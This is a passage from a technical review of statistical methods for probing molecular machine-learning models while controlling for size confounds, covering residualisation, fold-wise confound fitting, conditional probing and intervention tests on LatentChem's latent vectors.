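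Confusing the different scores can also lead to plain errors. Steier measured how well a linear probe predicts the HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest unoccupied orbitals, after removing composition. For the pretrained network MACE, the first version of the paper reported about 0.78. The later version reports 0.364 for the same network and dataset, using the representation-only procedure.

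Steier attributes the earlier figure to residualising the target but not the representation, which would let the probe use composition. The identities above make this unlikely. The residual target is uncorrelated with composition, so composition can't help a linear probe predict it. Residualising only the target also can't give a score above the partial R², which Steier reports as 0.644 for this network.

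The earlier figure, 0.783 in the old result files, matches a combined score. Composition alone explains 0.392 of the variance, and 0.644 of the remaining 0.608 is another 0.392, for a total of 0.784. The code most likely added the composition prediction back before scoring and never subtracted the composition-only score.

### Fitting the confound model inside each fold

Many probing studies use cross-validation instead of a single split. They divide the data into, say, five folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. A researcher can regress out size once on the whole dataset before making the folds, or separately within each training set. The first option is simpler, but it can badly distort the result.

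In the representation-only procedure, regressing on the whole dataset forces every coordinate of z̃ to have zero covariance with size across all the molecules, but not within each fold. If one coordinate happens to have a covariance of +0.01 with size in the four training folds, its covariance in the test fold must be −0.04, because the total must be zero and the test fold has a quarter as many molecules. The property y still increases with size, so the probe learns in training that a higher value of this coordinate goes with a higher y, but in the test fold the opposite is true.

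The error is tiny for one coordinate but adds up over hundreds, because every chance correlation with size in the training folds reverses in the test fold. Fitting the confound model inside the training folds prevents this. Each coordinate of z̃ then has exactly zero covariance with size in the training data, so a linear probe can't learn a chance link to size.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict gender from structural brain scans while controlling for brain size. Men's intracranial volume is about 15% larger on average, so a classifier could do well using overall size alone, and its accuracy would not be evidence of local differences in brain structure. When they regressed brain size out of the scans using the whole dataset, the classifier's accuracy was biased downward, in some scenarios to significantly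 below chance. Doing the regression inside each fold removed the bias in both the real scans and their simulations.

They also tested counterbalancing, which keeps only a subset of people for whom brain size and gender are unrelated. This produced the opposite bias, making accuracy too high, because the selection tended to discard the cases that were hardest to classify. A chemist who picks molecules of matched size to avoid regression could run into the same problem.

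In molecular probing, the distortion can be smaller but still visible. Steier used 2,000 small molecules and five folds. For ViSNet, another of the networks, the representation-only score was 0.444 with the whole-dataset regression and 0.513 with the fold-wise one. Fold-wise scores averaged about 0.04 higher across the networks, and the ranking of the networks stayed the same. The reversal of chance correlations seems a better explanation for the difference than Steier's, which is that the whole-dataset version removes a wider subspace, because both versions regress on the same six composition variables.

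The MACE result is consistent with this. A partial R² of 0.644 and a composition-only score of 0.389 imply a ΔR² of 0.39. The representation-only procedure gave 0.295 on the whole dataset and 0.364 fold by fold, which is closer but still a little low. The identities assume least squares and unlimited data, but these were ridge probes trained on 1,600 molecules at a time.

Fitting the confound regression on the whole dataset is much less risky when only the target is adjusted. It can still create correlations that reverse in the test fold, but only between the residual target and the confounds, which are usually few. With four confounds and 635,000 training molecules, as in the study by Elabid and colleagues, fitting on the whole dataset would give practically the same score as fitting on the training fold alone. The risk is greatest when the researcher adjusts a representation with many coordinates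 and has few examples, as is normal in brain imaging.

Neuroimaging researchers have compared the options. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* treats adjusting the brain data and adjusting the target as separate choices. The brain data can be left unadjusted, adjusted on the whole dataset or adjusted fold by fold, and the target can be left unadjusted or adjusted with coefficients from the training subset. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* predicted sex from resting-state scans while controlling for brain size and age. In that study, fold-wise regression gave estimates closer to the performance on new data than whole-dataset regression did.

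That study found mixed results, however, when the new data came from another dataset with a different distribution of confounds. Fold-wise fitting doesn't solve this. A size trend estimated on small molecules may be wrong for large ones, and the residuals of the large ones will then still partly depend on size.

Any other step that learns from the data should also use only the training data. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, a recent brain-decoding study, used only training data both to standardise the confounds and to fit the confound regression. Lu and colleagues also restrict standardisation and the choice of ridge penalty to the training folds.

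A linear regression removes only a linear trend, whether or not it is fitted fold-wise. If a coordinate of z depends on the square of the atom count, some of that dependence stays in z̃, where a more flexible probe may detect it. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with squared size terms and the product of their two size measures. The gain fell from 0.391 to 0.366 for ring count and from 0.144 to 0.138 for logP, so these nonlinear terms explain little of their result.

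### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) derives the added-inputs procedure from information theory. It studies language models, where word identity is a confound much like molecular size. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can label nouns and verbs well from the word alone. To measure what a model adds by reading the context, the researcher has to account for the information already in the word.

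Their method starts with a baseline B, such as the vector that the model assigns to a word before taking any context into account. One probe receives B together with the representation, written φ(X). A second probe receives B together with a row of zeros, which only keep the input the same length. The conditional score is the difference in performance:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

A more common approach is to train one probe on the representation and one on the baseline, and subtract:

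Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

The two differences can have opposite signs. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Such cases are fairly rare, so this representation would score worse than the plain word vectors, and the simple subtraction would give a negative number. The other difference would be positive, because the representation contains exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

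The same happens in the worked example. For z = u, subtracting the separate scores gives 0.09 − 0.81 = −0.72, although u raises the joint R² by 0.09. The subtraction lowers the score because z doesn't encode size, even though the researcher already has size. For a representation with c and u as separate coordinates, the subtraction correctly gives 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09. Subtracting separate scores works when a linear probe can read the whole confound from z, but otherwise it can underestimate what z adds.

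The information-theoretic version measures performance by log loss, the average of −log of the probability that the probe gave to the right answer. The researcher first chooses a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. The V-entropy of a label Y given an input R is the lowest average log loss that any probe in the family can reach:

H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[R](Y)]

Conditional V-information is the drop in V-entropy when the representation joins the baseline:

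I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

If V contained every possible function, this would be ordinary conditional mutual information, which measures all the information in the representation, however hard it is to extract. When V is restricted to simple probes, it measures only the information those probes can extract.

For numerical properties, conditional V-information is closely tied to partial R². Let V consist of bell-shaped (Gaussian) predictions whose mean is a linear function of the inputs and whose variance is the same for every molecule. The lowest log loss is then a constant plus half the logarithm of the unexplained variance, so that

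I_V = ½ log [(1 − R²(c)) / (1 − R²(c, z))] = −½ log(1 − partial R²)

In the worked example, conditional probing gives 0.46 bits for every representation that contains u, whether or not u is mixed with size. It therefore ranks representations of the same molecules in the same order as partial R².

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to the language models ELMo and RoBERTa, using linear probes and each model's context-free word vectors as the baseline. Earlier work had found that ELMo's first contextual layer contains more grammatical information than its second. Simple subtraction gave the same ordering for part of speech, with 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap was half as large.

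Simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later of RoBERTa's twelve contextual layers. Conditional probing showed that the information not available from the word vector persists much deeper into the network. The information that fades is the part the word vector already supplied. Conditioning made less difference for other properties. It narrowed the gaps between layers for grammatical relations and left the pattern for named entities and sentiment unchanged.

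A molecular model could produce the same illusion. If its later layers made atom count harder to decode, the raw scores for weight, ring count and every other size-related property would all fall, even if those layers kept all the chemical information that atom count doesn't provide.

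## Where have raw and residual scores led to different conclusions?

Two studies of molecular models report enough numbers to compare raw and residual scores. Elabid and colleagues probed three networks that compress SELFIES strings. Lu and colleagues probed LatentChem, then replaced the vectors they had probed to see whether the model's answers got worse. Controlling for size changed how the properties ranked in both studies. In LatentChem, the information that remained after this control made little difference to how well the model did its tasks.

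### Fifteen descriptors before and after residualising

Elabid and colleagues trained their networks on 80% of 794,403 molecules and scored the probes on a held-out 10%. Their main model generates its output string one token at a time. The other two, called the linear-attention and simple-attention models, generate all the tokens at once. These two differ in their attention mechanism, the part of a network that combines information from different tokens.

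They fitted a least-squares probe for each of 15 descriptors. They then residualised each descriptor against the four string statistics and refitted the probes. The table gives the main model's nine highest raw scores, with ranks among all 15.

| Descriptor | Raw score | Residual score |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-atom count | 0.975 (1st) | 0.655 (8th) |
| BertzCT | 0.951 (2nd) | 0.701 (4th) |
| Molecular weight | 0.948 (3rd) | 0.592 (10th) |
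| Ring count | 0.938 (4th) | 0.794 (2nd) |
| FractionCSP3 | 0.895 (5th) | 0.831 (1st) |
| Aromatic ring count | 0.894 (6th) | 0.756 (3rd) |
| TPSA | 0.806 (7th) | 0.686 (5th) |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptors | 0.801 (8th) | 0.676 (7th) |
| logP | 0.797 (9th) | 0.686 (6th) |

The main model represents size best when judged by raw scores, but when judged by residual scores it represents FractionCSP3 (the share of carbons with four single bonds) best, and the two simplest measures of size fall to eighth and tenth. Heavy-atom count follows string length so closely that the string statistics leave only a small part of it unexplained. That part is the residual target, and a linear probe recovers about two thirds of it.

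Ring count may keep its high residual score partly because of miscounted ring closures. In SELFIES, each closure takes one ring symbol, so a correct count of closures would predict ring count almost perfectly and leave little to probe. But ring symbols can also stand for numbers, as `[=Branch1]` did in the benzene string, and a simple token count would include those too. The residual would then contain the counting error, which could be some of what the probe predicts.

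The ranks also depend on the probe. In a second analysis, which used ridge probes and left out one of the 15 descriptors, FractionCSP3 still ranks first, but heavy-atom count ranks fifth instead of eighth.

### How much of a property the residual score covers

A residual score is a share of whatever variance the confounds leave unexplained, and that amount differs enormously between descriptors. If a linear probe can read the confounds from z, the three scores should satisfy

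raw = confound-only + (1 − confound-only) × residual

Elabid and colleagues report the confound-only score for five descriptors, which is enough for a check. One is synthetic accessibility, an estimate of how hard a molecule is to make.

| Descriptor | Confound-only | Residual | Raw, from the equation | Raw, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FractionCSP3 | 0.311 | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.895 |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptors | 0.381 | 0.676 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
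| TPSA | 0.379 | 0.686 | 0.805 | 0.806 |
| logP | 0.361 | 0.686 | 0.799 | 0.797 |
| Synthetic accessibility | 0.095 | 0.602 | 0.639 | 0.641 |

Four of the five agree to within 0.003, and FractionCSP3 differs by 0.011. So the string statistics can probably be read almost fully from the main model's vectors.

Heavy-atom count is not among the five, but solving the equation for its confound-only score gives (0.975 − 0.655) / (1 − 0.655), or about 0.93. Elabid and colleagues do not report this value, which is calculated from the published scores. It may be slightly low, because length alone would score 0.95 if the ordinary correlation between heavy-atom count and string length is as high as the rank correlation of 0.976.

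The residual scores for logP and heavy-atom count are almost the same, at 0.686 and 0.655, but the probe recovers roughly ten times as much of the total variance in logP. The confounds leave 64% of the variance in logP unexplained, and the probe recovers 69% of that, or 44% of the total. For heavy-atom count, the confounds leave only about 7% unexplained, and the probe recovers 66% of that, or about 5% of the total. This last figure is nearer 3% if the confound-only score is really 0.95.

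Heavy-atom count ranks last of all 15 descriptors by gain over the confound. Even the number of spiro atoms (atoms that are the only link between two rings) ranks higher, with a gain of about 0.07, although a linear probe can barely predict it (its raw score is 0.088). In the same model, heavy-atom count therefore ranks first of the 15 by raw score, eighth by residual score and last by gain over the confound.

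Elabid and colleagues' grouping of descriptors follows the gain more closely than the residual score. They label heavy-atom count, molecular weight, BertzCT and the two ring counts "confounded", and say that the five descriptors in the last table carry a chemically meaningful residual signal. The residual scores alone would not justify this grouping, since ring count, in the "confounded" group, has 0.794 and TPSA, in the other, only 0.686. The gains would justify it, since they run from about 0.05 to 0.33 for the "confounded" group and from about 0.42 to 0.57 for the other.

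### Comparing the three networks

| | Linear attention | Simple attention | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw score | 0.596 | 0.607 | 0.703 |
| Average residual score | 0.381 | 0.396 | 0.567 |
| Heavy-atom count, raw | 0.956 | 0.962 | 0.975 |
| Heavy-atom count, residual | 0.361 | 0.381 | 0.655 |
| Molecular weight, raw | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.948 |
| Molecular weight, residual | 0.380 | 0.311 | 0.592 |

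The main model scores highest on all 15 descriptors both before and after residualisation, so the choice between raw and residual scores does not affect which model ranks first. The linear-attention model is better at copying strings, rebuilding 99.8% of them exactly against 97.8% for the main model, but it has the lowest average probe scores of the three models.

The main model's average lead over simple attention grows from 0.096 on raw scores to 0.171 on residual scores. Most of this increase is arithmetic, so it is not good evidence that the model's advantage lies in chemistry rather than size. A residual score divides by the variance that the confounds leave unexplained, which for heavy-atom count is between a fourteenth and a twentieth of the total. The gap for that descriptor grows from 0.013 to 0.274. For FractionCSP3, where the confounds explain much less, it grows only from 0.111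 to 0.122. Residual scores still make some differences between the networks easier to see, because all three capture size so well that their raw scores on size-related descriptors are close to 1.

Molecular weight is the only property in the table on which two networks swap places. Simple attention is ahead by 0.004 on the raw score and behind by 0.069 on the residual score. This couldn't happen if a linear probe could read the string statistics perfectly from both networks. Both are tested on the same molecules, so they have the same confound-only score, and the equation above would then make the raw score rise with the residual score. Simple attention probably makes length easier to read, which raises its raw score for molecular weight without adding any chemical information. Its training supports this, because both weaker networks also had to predict the length of the string, and simple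 attention's training counted that task ten times as heavily.

However, the swap does not appear with ridge probes, where linear attention leads on both the raw score (0.950 to 0.919) and the residual score (0.581 to 0.317). The ridge penalty is not a plausible cause, because simple attention's residual score for weight barely changes between the two analyses, from 0.311 to 0.317, while linear attention's rises from 0.380 to 0.581. Something else must differ between the analyses, perhaps the vectors they used. Linear attention has the higher residual score in both, so that result looks more reliable than the swap.

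Elabid and colleagues also used small neural networks as probes, which reduced the main model's average lead over simple attention to 0.064 on raw scores and 0.100 on residual scores. They infer that both models hold much of the same information but that the main model arranges it more linearly. This seems right for the raw scores. The residual scores are harder to interpret because the confound regression was linear, so a flexible probe can pick up any curved dependence on length that the regression left behind. Steier found that flexible probes recover signal that a linear adjustment was supposed to have removed.

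### Directions in the latent space

The weights of a linear probe give the direction in which moving the representation z raises the probe's prediction fastest. Elabid and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the directions for properties and those for the string statistics. A cosine of 1 means the directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in magnitude.

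The directions for molecular weight, heavy-atom count and BertzCT are close to the direction for string length, and the directions for ring counts are close to the direction for ring tokens. Residualising brings most of these cosine similarities much nearer to zero, but the typical alignment is still higher than random directions would give. Elabid and colleagues conclude that residualisation suppresses the confounds but does not fully separate the directions.

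These cosines contain less independent evidence than they seem to. Suppose that the coordinates of z are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which the networks' training encourages. For two probes with weights w and v, the correlation between their predictions is then

wᵀv / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

and this is also the cosine between the two directions. If both probes predict well, the cosine will be close to the correlation between the properties themselves. The published numbers fit this closely:

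| Pair of descriptors | Correlation in the data | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight, heavy-atom count | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Heavy-atom count, BertzCT | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TPSA, hydrogen-bond acceptors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| FractionCSP3, aromatic ring count | −0.67 | −0.68 |
| Spiro atoms, bridgehead atoms | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The alignment between weight and length mostly reflects the fact that heavier molecules have longer strings. The cosines should therefore fall to about zero after residualisation, because the residual target is uncorrelated with the string statistics. The remaining alignment could come from coordinates with unequal variances or from string statistics that z doesn't capture perfectly, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the residual probe still relies on size.

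The last row is the exception. Elabid and colleagues take it as a sign that the model groups rare ring features together (bridgehead atoms are those where bridged rings join). But the probes for these two descriptors have raw scores of only 0.088 and 0.152, and the predictions of such weak probes can agree with each other far more than the properties do. A cosine of 0.60 between these predictions accounts for a correlation of only about 0.07 between the properties.

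### Steering with a "confounded" direction

An autoencoder allows a more demanding test because it can decode a shifted vector back into a molecule. Elabid and colleagues took 50 molecules, moved each molecule's vector in 100 steps along a probe's direction, decoded every step and recalculated the descriptor with RDKit. The median rose steadily for six descriptors: logP, FractionCSP3, TPSA, hydrogen-bond acceptors, heavy-atom count and BertzCT. Ring counts responded less regularly.

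Steering succeeded with heavy-atom count and BertzCT, which both belong to the "confounded" group. The test doesn't support Elabid and colleagues' suggestion that the model's treatment of these descriptors is therefore more than a simple effect of string length or token counts. They steered with directions fitted to the raw properties, and the raw direction for heavy-atom count nearly coincides with the one for length. Moving along a pure length direction would also produce longer strings, which have more atoms, so the steady rise is what one would expect if the direction encoded only length.

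The test does show that the direction affects the decoder's output, which no probe score can establish. One could test whether heavy-atom count has its own direction by steering along the direction for the residual target and checking whether atom count rises while string length stays constant. Elabid and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on the linear-attention model for logP, FractionCSP3 and hydrogen-bond acceptors. The raw directions did not clearly stand out from residual, confound or even random ones.

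A steering curve for one descriptor also doesn't show what happens to the others. TPSA and hydrogen-bond acceptors have nearly the same direction, so steering one almost certainly moves the other. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) tests for such side effects in a different kind of molecule generator. It switches one structural concept on or off and measures how often the remaining concepts stay the same. They stayed the same significantly more often when the set of concepts was chosen to be uncorrelated.

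The distance moved also matters. Elabid and colleagues moved up to 150 units in each direction. Training pulls the vectors towards a standard normal distribution, in which a typical vector has a length of √256, or 16. The pull was weak, so real vectors may be longer, but the ends of the paths probably lie well outside the range the decoder was trained on. SELFIES guarantees a valid molecule even there, so a valid output doesn't show that a vector is within that range.

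### LatentChem's vectors

In *LatentChem*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) introduced the model and finished its training with rewards for correct and well-formatted answers. The model stopped writing out its reasoning and answered straight after its continuous vectors, although the rewards did not favour short answers. When they replaced the earliest vectors with random noise, performance tended to fall. They concluded that the vectors are functionally essential and that the model reasons in continuous space.

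Lu and colleagues asked whether the vectors need to come from the molecule in question. Their size-controlled probes show that the vectors contain information about that molecule, since they improve predictions of logP, TPSA and ring count, though not of molecular weight. The test used 200 molecules from ChEBI-20, a collection of molecules with written descriptions.

Lu and colleagues measured the same gains for the model's input context (the vectors that encode the molecule before any latent steps) and for two latent-reasoning models of their own. They trained one with a curriculum that gradually replaced written reasoning steps with vectors, and the other to answer directly from the start. Each cell below gives ΔR², then the partial R² calculated from it.

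| Representation | logP | TPSA | Ring count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentChem, latent vectors | 0.144 / 0.40 | 0.089 / 0.49 | 0.391 / 0.74 |
| LatentChem, input context | 0.212 / 0.59 | 0.123 / 0.68 | 0.467 / 0.88 |
| Curriculum model | 0.229 / 0.64 | 0.130 / 0.72 | 0.458 / 0.87 |
| Direct model | 0.232 / 0.64 | 0.127 / 0.70 | 0.456 / 0.86 |

The reversal between logP and TPSA appears in every row. Size leaves about twice as much variance unexplained in logP as in TPSA (36% against 18%), so the order reverses whenever the gain for logP is between one and two times the gain for TPSA. The reversal therefore reflects these 200 molecules more than any of the models.

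The input context also scores higher than the latent vectors on all three properties. The same holds for 30 labels that record whether a molecule contains a given functional group or local structure, where the average precision is 0.342 from size alone, 0.571 with the latent vectors and 0.712 with the input context. So LatentChem's latent steps don't make this information easier for a linear probe to read.

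### Swapping one molecule's vectors for another's

After showing that the vectors carry information beyond size, Lu and colleagues replaced each molecule's ten latent vectors with those of another molecule from the same task, keeping the original molecule and its context in place. They did this for 200 descriptions and for 600 optimisation problems, in which the model has to modify a molecule to improve some property. In other runs they used the average vectors for the task, set all the vectors to zero, or blocked the model's access to them. The table gives METEOR scores for the descriptions, which measure word overlap with a reference text, and scores for one of the six optimisation tasks, which targets the protein JNK3.

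| Latent vectors supplied | Descriptions (METEOR) | JNK3 (predicted improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| The molecule's own | 0.156 | 0.091 |
| Another molecule's | 0.154 | 0.086 |
| Average over molecules | 0.156 | 0.086 |
| All zeros | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| None | 0.061 | 0.052 |

With vectors swapped in from another molecule, the model kept between 94.5% and 103.3% of its original score across all seven tasks. None of the 600 optimisation answers produced this way matched the molecule that supplied the vectors or the model's answer for that molecule. A single set of vectors, averaged over 40 other molecules and reused for every input, did about as well as each molecule's own vectors.

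Removing the vectors lowers performance, but for descriptions much of the drop seems to come from a change in format. Without them, the model goes back to writing numbered steps, and the average final answer shrinks from 123 words to 17. METEOR scores only the final answer, so it misses any chemistry that has moved into the steps. When another language model judged the chemical accuracy of the full responses, it showed no clear preference for those written with the vectors. Lu and colleagues therefore compare the vectors to a soft prompt, a fixed series of learned vectors that prepares a model for a task as a written instruction would.

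The way the vectors vary partly explains how a probe can read ring count from them even though their content hardly matters. Lu and colleagues split the variance of the vectors for the description task into a part shared by all molecules at each step (96.2%), a part specific to each molecule across all steps (0.8%) and an interaction between the two (3.0%). The probes used the average over the ten steps, which cancels the interaction, so everything they found came from the 0.8% specific to each molecule.

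Lu and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to the same spread before fitting the probe, as is usual, so the small size of these differences doesn't hamper it. The rest of the model receives the vectors without rescaling. A typical swap changed the vectors by only about 8% of their size, and random noise of up to 25% left the description score above 99% of its original value.

Small differences can't fully explain this, though. In the two models that Lu and colleagues trained, the parts that depend on the molecule make up 17% and 29% of the variance, but swapping still changed the description scores by less than half a percent.

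The models may ignore this information, or they may take the same facts from the molecule itself, which stays in their input during a swap. Lu and colleagues say that they can't distinguish the two possibilities. LatentChem also uses its latent vectors to update the molecular context, and the swaps left that updated context in place. To test whether this mattered, they combined a fixed set of vectors with the context from before any updates. The description score was 0.153, against 0.148 with the molecule's own vectors and the same context.

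The 95% interval for the change in description score runs from −0.0086 to +0.0035, so a loss of about 5% is still possible. Only 16.5% of the descriptions stayed word for word the same after a swap, so the vectors do influence what the model writes, even if the text gets no worse on average.

The swaps also don't directly refute the noise test by Ye and colleagues, because noise in an early vector spreads to the later ones and to the molecular context, whereas Lu and colleagues replaced the finished series. Lu and colleagues suggest that the noise may have pushed the vectors outside the range the model can handle, rather than destroying reasoning about the molecule. In their own tests, noise as large as the vectors cut the description score to 61%. They have not shown that noise pushed the vectors out of range in the earlier experiment.

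### Four kinds of disagreement

The conflicts in these two studies have different causes, and a better probe would not resolve all of them.

Heavy-atom count has a higher raw score than FractionCSP3 but a lower residual score, because string statistics predict heavy-atom count much better. Both rankings can be correct, and publishing the confound-only score next to each probe score is enough to explain why they differ.

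When models are compared on the same molecules, the confound-only score is the same for every model, so ΔR² and partial R² always rank the models in the same order. A raw score or a target-only residual score can rank them differently if the confounds are easier to read from one model than from another. Probing each model for the confounds would show whether that is the cause, as it probably was for molecular weight in the two weaker autoencoders.

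Whether LatentChem's vectors add more information about logP or about TPSA depends on whether one measures the gain as a share of the total variance or of the variance left after removing confounds. The researcher has to say which share matters for the question.

Controlling for size can't show whether a model uses the information that a probe reads from its representation, even if the partial R² is 1. Testing this requires an intervention, and interventions have found both readable information that models don't use and information that models use but probes miss.

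Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model trained to count objects. They copied activations from one image's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches containing objects, yet replacing those patches' activations had no effect on the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate on the same patches, but replacing their activations could change the predicted count. A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that activations are irrelevant to the model's prediction.

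The mismatch can also occur within a single probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that detects true statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activations down into 16,384 features and ranked these twice, by how strongly they align with the probe's weights and by how strongly they affect the model's answer of "True" or "False". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, whereas removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%. The gap persisted but narrowed, to 12% against 8.5%, on statements that had not been used for the ranking.

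Researchers often test whether a model uses what a probe found by deleting the probe's direction. However, *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that a new probe can find the same information in the remaining dimensions. If the model's accuracy barely drops after the deletion, the model may therefore still be using that information. The proposed remedy is to remove a whole subspace and compare the damage with the damage from removing a random subspace of the same size.

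Chemistry also has an example of the opposite mismatch, in which a poor probe score at one layer badly underestimates what the model can do with a molecule. Raja and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B estimates logP and TPSA much better when asked directly than linear probes do from its 24th layer, in all the notations they tried. They suggest that the model works out the values while generating its answer instead of storing them in a linearly readable form. The values might also be easier to read at another layer.

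## Why is the remaining signal harder to interpret?

A raw score for molecular weight measures how well a probe predicts weight. A residual score is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on which confounds the researcher subtracted, how accurately those confounds capture size, and whether size is a nuisance or part of the property. Residual scores for "molecular weight" from two studies can therefore measure different things.

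### A new target under the old name

As the example of triclosan and its three chlorines showed, weight adjusted for heavy-atom count mostly reflects which elements a molecule contains. Hydrogens also contribute, but less. Benzene and hexane both have six carbons, but hexane has eight more hydrogens and weighs 86.2, compared with 78.1 for benzene. Replacing the CH3 group at one end of hexane with a chlorine adds 20.4, and replacing it with a bromine adds 64.9. It would therefore be clearer to probe for the number of halogens directly and report the result as a halogen-count score.

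Residual TPSA measures whether a molecule is more polar than usual for its size. Suppose TPSA rises by 3.75 square ångströms per heavy atom, as in the earlier illustrative collection. Aspirin has 13 heavy atoms and a TPSA of 63.6, which is 14.9 above the expected value. A molecule with 30 heavy atoms and the same TPSA would be 48.9 below its expected value. A probe for the residual therefore has to give the two molecules very different values. Chemists often use TPSA to judge whether a drug will cross the gut wall, but the usual rules of thumb use total TPSA, which the residual alone doesn't give.

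Sometimes the new meaning is what a researcher wants. *The nature of ligand efficiency* (Kenny, 2019) proposes using residuals instead of dividing binding strength by atom count. The chemist fits the trend of binding strength against size and ranks compounds by how far they lie above or below it. A large positive residual may point to an interaction that the other compounds lack, and a large negative one may point to a missing group.

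Kenny demonstrates this with seven compounds that bind to an enzyme called protein kinase B. The fitted line is

−ΔG = 0.85 + 0.42 × heavy atoms

in kilocalories per mole, with an R² of 0.89. A higher −ΔG means stronger binding. One compound falls 1.7 below the line, and it is the only one without a pyrazole, a five-membered ring containing two nitrogens. When Kenny leaves it out, R² rises to 0.98 and the largest residuals shrink to −0.6 and +0.5. Even these do not purely reflect how well a compound fits the enzyme. Kenny attributes about 0.4 of the −0.6 to the sample being a mixture of two mirror-image forms. And because all six remaining compounds contain the pyrazole, their residuals can't show how much it contributes.

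A residual's meaning can even reverse if the original property is added back to the analysis. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* discusses a measure of resilience that compares people's cognitive performance with what an adverse factor such as brain atrophy predicts. Among people with equal performance, a higher resilience score means more atrophy. Similarly, among molecules of equal weight, the one with the highest residual weight has the fewest atoms.

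### Small errors count for more

When the confounds explain most of a property, the residual target has little variance, and any error takes up a larger share of it. Suppose that some source of error adds an amount e to a probe's mean squared error. The two scores then fall by

loss in raw R² = e / Var(y)

loss in residual R² = e / [(1 − R²(c)) Var(y)]

The second loss is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − R²(c)). Among the 200 molecules that Lu and colleagues probed, two measures of size predicted weight with an R² of 0.984, so the factor is about 62. If the weights have a standard deviation of 100, the residuals have a standard deviation of 12.6.

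| Source of error | Loss in raw R² | Loss in residual R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding weights to the nearest 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Probe errors with a standard deviation of 5 | 0.003 | 0.16 |
| Probe errors with a standard deviation of 10 | 0.010 | 0.63 |

Outliers also matter more. In this example, the squared residuals of 200 molecules add up to about 32,000. Another molecule, with three bromines in place of carbons, would have a residual of about 195, or about 38,000 when squared. That molecule would then account for more than half of the variance the probe has to explain.

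Published scores show the effect. When Elabid and colleagues switched from least squares to ridge probes, the raw score for heavy-atom count rose by 0.013 and the residual score by 0.114. For FractionCSP3, which the string statistics predict much less well, the increases were 0.020 and 0.023.

Sampling error grows in the same way. Lu and colleagues give a narrow 95% interval, from −0.0017 to +0.0004, for what LatentChem's vectors add to the prediction of weight. Dividing by the 1.6% of the variance that size leaves unexplained widens this to a partial R² interval of about −0.10 to +0.02.

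### Each choice of confounds asks a different question

A straight-line fit leaves behind any curved dependence on size. For example, if a property equals the square of the heavy-atom count, and the count is normally distributed with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 6, a straight line in the count explains 97.2% of the variance. The other 2.8% still depends only on size. A representation with one coordinate for the count and one for its square would predict that remainder perfectly, so its residual score would be 1 even though it contains no information beyond size.

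Adding curved terms to the confound model fixes this but makes the estimates less precise. When Lu and colleagues added quadratic size terms, the 95% interval for the gain in ring count widened from 0.30–0.52 to 0.21–0.64. The estimated gain for TPSA rose slightly, from 0.089 to 0.106, so a more flexible adjustment doesn't always lower the result.

Adding further descriptors to the confounds changes the target again. For molecular weight, the sequence is short:

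| Subtracted from weight | What the residual still reflects |
|---|---|
| Heavy-atom count | Elements and hydrogens |
| Heavy-atom count and hydrogen count | Elements other than hydrogen |
| The count of every element | Nothing |

The last residual is zero because a molecule's formula fixes its weight. A score near zero would then say nothing about the model.

Nutrition researchers face a similar problem because the energy from sugar is part of a person's total energy intake. *Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research* compares four ways of adjusting for this and finds that they do not all estimate the same effect. Holding total energy fixed gives the effect of eating sugar instead of other foods. Subtracting the energy trend from sugar intake and using the residual is mathematically identical. Holding only the energy from other foods fixed gives the effect of eating additional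 sugar.

The same distinction applies to atoms. Suppose that each carbon raises logP by 0.4 and each oxygen lowers it by 1.0, in molecules whose only heavy atoms are carbon and oxygen. Then

logP = 0.4 × carbons − 1.0 × oxygens = 0.4 × heavy atoms − 1.4 × oxygens

With the number of carbons fixed, one more oxygen lowers logP by 1.0. With the total number of heavy atoms fixed, it lowers logP by 1.4, because the oxygen replaces a carbon. Both coefficients are exact, but they describe different changes to a molecule.

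Adjusting for more variables can also change the question without the researcher noticing. *Theory and performance of substitution models for estimating relative causal effects* gives the example of someone who wants the effect of sugar and adjusts for carbohydrates, alcohol and total energy as "important confounders". The result is the effect of eating sugar in place of protein, fat and fibre. A chemist who adjusts for nitrogen count as well as heavy-atom count makes a similar change. An extra oxygen can then replace a carbon or a halogen, but no longer a nitrogen.

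### Size measured imperfectly

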